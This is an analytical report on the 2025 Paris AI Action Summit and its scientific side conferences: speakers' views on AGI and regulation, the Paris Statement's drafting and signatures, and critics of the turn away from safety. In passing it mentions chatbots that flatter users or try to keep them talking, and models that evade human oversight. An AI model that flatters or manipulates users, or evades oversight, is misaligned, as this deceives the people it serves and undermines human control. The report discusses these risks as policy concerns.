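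McDermid called the keynote brilliant but thought Jordan's mix of computer science, statistics and economics also needed safety engineering, sociology and ethics, because real trade-offs are more complex than a game between two parties. The objection matters most for severe risks, because the victims of a catastrophic accident may never have dealt with the company that caused it, unlike a user who can weigh a free service against some lost privacy.

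Russell and Tegmark wanted governments to check AI systems before release. In AFP's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025), an interview published as the conferences opened, Russell said that developers should have to supply statistical evidence or a mathematical proof that others can inspect. Tegmark cited the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model. He said that drug companies do not tell the FDA they will inevitably release a product next year, and that the sandwich shop next to OpenAI's headquarters faced more safety standards than AI did.

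The comparison with drug trials is imperfect because a trial tests one product for a stated use, while people put a general-purpose model to countless uses. Participants in the thresholds session at Palaiseau doubted that anyone could yet calculate the risks. At La Muette, Benjamin Hilton of the British AI safety institute presented a more modest method called the safety case, in which a developer makes a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Engineers in other high-risk industries already use safety cases. Tegmark has since defended a ban on superintelligence in a debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball, who stressed the value of experiment and competition. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* lists the limits of FDA-style regulation among the points they debated.

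Jordan's approach is more compatible with drug-style approval than it sounds. Jordan, Stephen Bates and others used the FDA as their main example in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022). A company knows more than the regulator about how promising its drug is, and it decides whether to pay for a trial based on the odds of approval. If a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing, the expected return is $50 million, so the company has a financial incentive to test drugs it knows are useless. A looser standard of evidence encourages companies to test more of these drugs. An AI regulator that approved models would face the same problem, and Jordan's method could help it decide how strict to be.

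According to Knott's notes, LeCun called AI regulation "medieval" and said that Europe "has nothing to offer" cutting-edge research. The notes don't include his reasons, but HEC Paris reports one of his worries, that rivalry between states would tempt governments to outlaw open-source models. LeCun argued that a few companies on the American West Coast or in China should not control culture and knowledge. Most of the scientists at Palaiseau also favoured open models, according to IP Paris. Requiring approval before release would be especially awkward for such models, because a developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

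Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and computer science professor at Johns Hopkins University, told a panel at La Muette that "we don't currently know what limits and requirements and standards" to impose, so governments should build the capacity to act now and settle the rules later. *Regulatory Markets*, her paper with Clark, proposes one way to do this. Governments would set the goals and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to buy the services of one of them. The private regulators would compete to find better technical methods, while elected governments would keep the decisions about values. This designed market is much closer to Jordan's thinking than to Tegmark's.

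### Is safety the right frame?

At Palaiseau, Danielle Allen argued for democratic control of AI when she called for going beyond "mere AI safety". She asked how to design systems that serve citizens and strengthen democracy, and she rejected leaving the answer to technical experts or the market. Someone could hold these views and also support tests for dangerous models.

Allen had also written on the subject with Siddarth, Acemoglu and others. *How AI Fails Us* criticises the pursuit of autonomous machines that outperform people, arguing that it concentrates power in an engineering elite. The paper's other co-authors include Jordan, who like Allen spoke at Palaiseau, and Kate Crawford, who spoke at La Muette. Both conferences therefore had speakers who had criticised the AGI project as a bad use of technology.

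The economist Joseph Stiglitz told IASEAI '25 that AI's main problems are social and political. He said the alignment problem lay with companies, whose interests do not match society's. SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), a detailed set of notes from the conference, records him saying that the invisible hand often seems invisible because "it's not there". He expected AI to widen inequality, above all between countries, and thought that rapid progress would probably leave one company dominant. He thought regulation could help but would always be imperfect. Jordan was more hopeful about markets, but he and both economists were asking who gains from a system once everyone in it has followed their own interests.

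The journalist Maria Ressa blamed an online information system that "rewards lying" for the election of autocratic leaders, first in the Philippines and then in the United States. She singled out recommendation algorithms and held the AI researchers in the audience responsible. Philip Chetwynd of Agence France-Presse called the emergency "existential", a word that AI safety researchers usually reserve for threats to humanity's survival.

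At Palaiseau, David Cox of IBM warned that AI's demand for computing could outstrip the world's energy production by 2035 or 2040, and he and Schölkopf recommended smaller models. In a later talk on the environment, Crawford replied, in effect, with the Jevons paradox, which holds that people often use more of a resource when they use it more efficiently. Just as better roads can bring more traffic, cheap models like DeepSeek's may bring more use of AI. She wanted regulators to make companies account for their energy sources, emissions and the whole life of their products, and suggested that risk assessments under the EU's AI Act could cover climate.

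Some talks at La Muette fit neither side of the argument about present and future harms. Margaret Mitchell, an ethicist at Hugging Face, said that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, a conclusion Tegmark would share. Evi Micha examined how developers train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard statistical method for combining those choices violates some basic principles of fair collective decision-making, and Micha proposed new rules, a mathematical approach to the question Allen raised about serving citizens.

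### How the accounts compare

Knott thought that the IP Paris conference "seemed to feature more people from the anti-regulation camp". He gave that conference one slide, which names only LeCun, and gave IASEAI '25 five slides. His description fits LeCun but not the other speakers whose views are on record. Jordan wanted a different kind of regulation, Allen wanted democratic governance, and Schölkopf said that regulating AI should be a matter for the whole of society. Speakers who doubted that AGI is near did not necessarily oppose regulation.

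At Palaiseau, McDermid heard Bengio say in the session on the International AI Safety Report that his biggest concern was the pace of change, which had been significant even since the report was finished in late 2024. Participants also discussed AI systems that act on their own, cyberattacks and the concentration of power in a few organisations, and generally agreed that good regulation can help innovation. At the symposium on trustworthy AI, McDermid was struck by Wendy Hall's remark that trust comes from keeping commitments, which made him think of the safety promises that companies had made at Seoul. McDermid contributed to the report, so he was likely to notice talk about safety, but his account is more detailed than Knott's single slide and deserves more weight.

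Attendees also left La Muette with different impressions. Forrester describes a sense of "existential urgency" throughout. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, praised the conference for engaging seriously with present-day harms. According to a summary of *I Met the 'Godfathers of AI' in Paris* (2025), the Guardian columnist Alexander Hurst found the experts divided between those concerned with future threats and those concerned with present dangers, with dire warnings from both camps.

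The differences probably come largely from which sessions people attended. According to SCTY's notes, the main talks centred on AGI and tool AI, but the posters and smaller sessions dealt with psychological harm to marginalised groups, consent to the use of data, and chatbots that flatter users or try to keep them talking. The notes need some care because they list different jobs for several members of the final panel than the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account does. The notes are still useful on what people discussed, and they support both Forrester and Pfefferkorn.

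The sources also disagree on when Jordan spoke. HEC Paris says Jordan opened the conference, while the programme published by IP Paris lists Jordan's plenary on the second afternoon. HEC Paris is probably right. AFP quoted Jordan's attack on "hype and hysteria" on the Thursday, and Ana-Paula Correia, who watched the talks on YouTube and blogged about them, lists a Jordan keynote that day as well as the evening discussion with LeCun and Schölkopf. If Jordan did speak on the first day, the audience heard the case against AGI a day before Bengio's account of the risks.

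### Evidence since the conferences

Later results have gone against the sceptics' forecasts more than against their other arguments. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A system that does this is hard to describe as merely retelling stories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI helps with the research. That makes Jordan's "hype and hysteria" look too dismissive. But the geometry conjecture and the well-specified tasks all had clear goals, while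 Jordan doubted that a machine can know what a person wants when nobody has spelled it out. Neither result tests LeCun's claim about learning from the physical world, or shows whether people could control a system more capable than themselves. Jordan was still calling AGI mostly a PR term in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), released the same month as the Erdős result. Russell had told the New Delhi summit in February that governments were letting companies play "Russian roulette" with every human being, according to The European Conservative's *Top Scientist*.

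## The summit's texts and the argument over its turn from safety

Governments had nearly settled the summit's closing text, the Paris Statement, by the end of both conferences' first day. The EU's member states finished voting on it at 7:09 pm on 6 February, and every delegation agreed that the European Commission should endorse it, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Only Italy added a reservation, saying it would decide later whether to join the planned platform for public-interest AI because it did not yet have enough details.

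The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), released on 11 February, differs in only one sentence of substance from the Council of the European Union's copy of 7 February. That sentence originally stated that participants "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, but in the final version they only take note of discussions in other forums.

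### From Bletchley to Paris in four points

| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Paris Statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks named | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | None |
| Thresholds or tests promised | Better tools for safety testing | Risk thresholds from companies; proposals for thresholds from ministers | None |
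| Scientific report acknowledged | Not by name | Yes, with the final version due before Paris | No |
| Follow-up fixed | A meeting in 2024 and further "AI Safety Summits" | The French summit, as a deadline | Four events outside the series |

The Bletchley signatories did not name the scientific report in their declaration, but a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament lists it among the summit's outcomes. At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU planned to use such assessments to "guide and align" their policies, according to the text published by the Australian government. The Paris signatories did not mention the finished report in their statement, although it had come out less than two weeks earlier. They endorsed the UN's planned scientific panel on AI instead.

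The signatories of the Paris Statement wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The Australian government describes the Statement as building on the two earlier declarations. This is a fair description of how the signatories acknowledged the earlier summits, but they added only two promises about risk, which were to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

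The signatories' more concrete plans included the public-interest platform, founded by nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya. The signatories also supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and an observatory at the International Energy Agency to study AI's energy use. The agency's head said the energy observatory would launch on 10 April, according to Climate Action.

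### Counting the signatures

Counts of the countries that signed range from 57 to 61. The Élysée's first list numbers 58 countries but includes Estonia twice, so it names 57. *The Paris AI Summit*, an Oxford commentary by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green published two days later, also gives 57. The Élysée's list includes 15 other bodies, among them the UN, the OECD, the research institute Inria and the AI company Hugging Face.

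A corrected list removes the duplicate entry for Estonia and adds Cambodia, which makes 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. This list appears in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), and the Prime Minister of Canada published the same names. Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the same two bodies, while CSIS gave 61 as the total for countries and regional blocs together. Late signatures may account for the higher figures, since the Reuters journalists Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported the Élysée as saying that more countries could join in the hours after the event. Fifty-eight is the safest number of countries for the summit itself, because two governments published the names.

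Twenty-two of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley are on that list. The United States, Britain, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the Philippines are not. China, which had not joined the Seoul ministers' statement, signed in Paris.

### Why Washington and London refused

A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal well enough with harder questions of national security. The spokesperson added that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. Tasioulas and colleagues suspected that Britain also wanted to stay aligned with Washington. Britain's stated objection, that the text was too weak on security, is close to what many safety advocates thought, but it doesn't rule out this other motive.

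The United States gave no immediate reason. Laura Caroli of CSIS reports that the Americans objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a Times report that the Americans had insisted that the text leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final Statement refers to the UN several times and has a passage on energy, so they can have got their way only on existential risk. That subject was already missing from the Council's copy of 7 February, so if the demand shaped the text, it did so before the leaders arrived.

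Vice-President JD Vance addressed the leaders on 11 February, in his first speech abroad. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, criticised European rules on online content and privacy, and said that AI would never replace human beings. He also told leaders to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, since the rules might protect it from competitors.

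Tasioulas and colleagues thought several of these points supported regulation, whether or not Vance intended this. Fair competition may require antitrust action against the large technology companies, and an AI economy that favours workers may require stronger labour protections. The Paris signatories had also listed avoiding "market concentration" and improving the future of work among their priorities, so the American position was closer to the text than the refusal to sign suggests.

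In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford agreed with Vance about over-regulation in Europe and the need to protect American chips from theft. But he disputed Vance's claim about dominant companies, because large technology firms generally lobby against regulation. He also saw no evidence for Vance's promise that AI would not replace people.

### What the companies had delivered

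The Seoul commitments were due by the summit. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original sixteen signatories and found that ten had not fully kept their promise by 10 February. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, divides the same results into six companies that fully complied, four that partly complied and six that fell short.

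These figures are compatible with the twelve published policies in METR's March 2025 review, because METR counted any published policy and included companies that joined after Seoul. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists ten of the original sixteen companies, plus Magic and Nvidia. Ten is also the total of the tracker's six full and four partial cases. Of the remaining six companies, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had covered only on-device AI. Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI and France's Mistral AI had published nothing that METR counted. Wildeford was struck that nobody in Paris seemed to care about Mistral's missing framework, although Macron's government promoted the company as a national champion.

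Companies had begun to publish the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, but some had not yet set usable thresholds. Mowshowitz reviewed three frameworks that appeared shortly before the summit. Microsoft would begin its checks when training used 10^26 computing operations, or when it expected a model to match the best available. It would hold back a model that could do several days' worth of varied human work on its own. Mowshowitz liked that definition but saw nothing to stop Microsoft's managers from bypassing it. xAI named five tests it would run but not the scores that would trigger countermeasures, and it marked every page as a draft.

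AI companies have since retreated from some of their safety pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports on a Future of Life Institute index, whose reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause. The institute is Max Tegmark's organisation and campaigns for stricter rules, so it grades the companies as a critic.

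### The case that governments dropped promised work

Yoshua Bengio wrote after the summit that, given the science, leaders should take AI's major risks "much more seriously", and that the summit had missed the opportunity to do so. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called it a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by the company. His complaint differed from Bengio's in that he wanted the next summit to address keeping democracies in the lead and an upheaval in the labour market, as well as AI's risks. Vance also wanted democracies to stay in the lead, and the planned job observatories were a small step towards addressing the labour market upheaval.

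Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* charges more broadly that governments entirely ignored the promises made in Seoul. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, had leaked a draft of the Statement the week before, and Stuart Russell called the text's silence on catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Wildeford argued that governments can agree on the outcomes they want from companies only by meeting together, because each country and company has reasons to hold back when acting alone. He thought reaching such an agreement was the summit's sole purpose, and that it failed to do so.

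Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, which is on the Élysée's first list of signatories, told Axios in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* that the right people had come and that the important conversations about safety were taking place, even if the official actions brought no tangible progress. This answered the critics only in part, because she was defending the gathering and they were complaining about what governments agreed there.

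The texts support the critics on that point. The Paris Statement has no thresholds, no tests and no mention of the severe risks that ministers had described nine months earlier. But "broken promises" is too strong a description of what the governments did, because at Seoul they had declared only an ambition to develop proposals. Mowshowitz also went too far in writing that the leaked text did not mention transparency or previous commitments. Both are in the Council's copy and in the final version.

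Tegmark thought countries had refused to sign because the text was weak, as Davies reports in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, an article for Euronews. That fits what Britain said but not the reported American objections, which were to things the text contained.

The critics also argued that powerful AI might arrive soon. Amodei expected AI that could outdo people at nearly every mental task as early as 2026 and almost certainly by 2030, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI might arrive within five years. Transformer treated these forecasts as warnings from the people building the systems. Vance's suspicion of companies that ask for regulation also applies to the forecasts, since a company may gain from making its product sound powerful. But the case for continuing the Seoul summit's work did not depend on them. Ministers had agreed that AI help with biological weapons would be a severe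 risk, and a system far short of AGI could provide such help.

### The case for leaving the safety frame

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed the change. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) argued that "AI safety" had always suggested machines escaping human control and threatening humanity, a scenario he considered far-fetched. He said governments had adopted the term partly to calm people who feared this, and that it distracted them from real dangers, including chemical and biological weapons made by non-experts, cyberattacks and disinformation. He wanted testing institutes to continue, whatever they were called. He even thought the United States and Britain should have signed, because their signatures would have completed the shift away from speculative risks.

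MacCarthy's own list of real dangers is the best evidence against his view that governments in Paris turned from speculative risks to real ones. His three examples were biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. The Paris signatories did not mention the first two, and they covered disinformation under "information integrity". MacCarthy also wrote that the Seoul summit had dealt with safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns", although ministers there gave innovation and inclusivity separate sections in their statement.

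Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the shift for a different reason. They thought a focus on existential threats was too narrow, and that the Paris signatories had addressed common concerns about work, human rights, inclusion and sustainability. They still called the summit a missed opportunity, because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a shared approach to regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh answered, as Velasco and colleagues had argued before the summit, that other international bodies already dealt with those wider subjects.

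People who cared most about present harms were also dissatisfied. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the text didn't adequately address real-world risks. Jessica Galissaire of the think tank Renaissance Numérique said that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more". She attributed the weak wording to the number of countries that had to agree on it. She was more hopeful about the energy observatory, one of the few plans that people could later check. The broader agenda therefore produced few firm commitments on the newer subjects to replace those on frontier AI.

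### Safety at the side events

Caroli thought that safety had almost vanished from the official documents and the leaders' speeches but was still actively discussed at the side events. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote more bitterly that discussion of risk was "excised" and that participants had to organise their own presentations on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around Paris. He and Transformer complained that the International AI Safety Report ended up in a back room.

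The scientific days support Caroli's version better than Ó hÉigeartaigh's. Bengio had presented the report in a plenary session at the official conference in Palaiseau, and the OECD and the British institute had discussed risk thresholds there in an official side event. The organisers of the wider week therefore gave frontier risks a place, though leaders were not present and the subject did not carry over into the main event.

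Yet Caroli doesn't name the IP Paris conference or IASEAI '25. Neither do Ó hÉigeartaigh, Transformer, MacCarthy, Wildeford, Mowshowitz, Tasioulas and colleagues, Davies or Axios. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a European Policy Centre commentary that criticises the lack of substantial safety commitments, doesn't name them either. Several of these pieces quote Russell or Tegmark, who had both spoken at La Muette days earlier, without mentioning the event. The writers who did discuss the conferences, such as John McDermid and Alistair Knott, had mostly been there.

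There is no evidence that anything from either conference reached the Paris Statement. The EU's members had approved the wording before the second day began, and IASEAI issued its call to action only at the end of its conference. The closest overlap is the UN scientific panel, the subject of a guest session at Palaiseau, but governments had already committed to the panel in the UN's Global Digital Compact. The one sentence that changed after 7 February has no visible connection to either conference. Scientists may have influenced the drafters earlier, through the summit's working groups, but the work on thresholds does not appear in the text.

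### The series after Paris

The British government said that its institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. MacCarthy took this as support for his view. But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had also said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", so the government had not dismissed this risk, which MacCarthy found far-fetched.

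Commentators disagreed about whether the summits were still worth holding. Some European officials told CSIS that they might call for an end to them and rely on the UN and other existing bodies instead. Torchio thought the series remained the best hope for international coordination. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against steering the next summit back to Bletchley's goals, arguing that combining extreme risks with diversity, inclusion and economic growth would weaken the work on all of them. He wanted separate security talks limited to the most advanced models, and expected the United States to find these easier to accept.

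India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and safety advocates again held their own event there, AI Safety Connect. Wildeford had expected India to repeat the mistakes of Paris by default, because its approach to AI seemed close to France's, but he also thought the consensus on AI would be quite different again by 2026.
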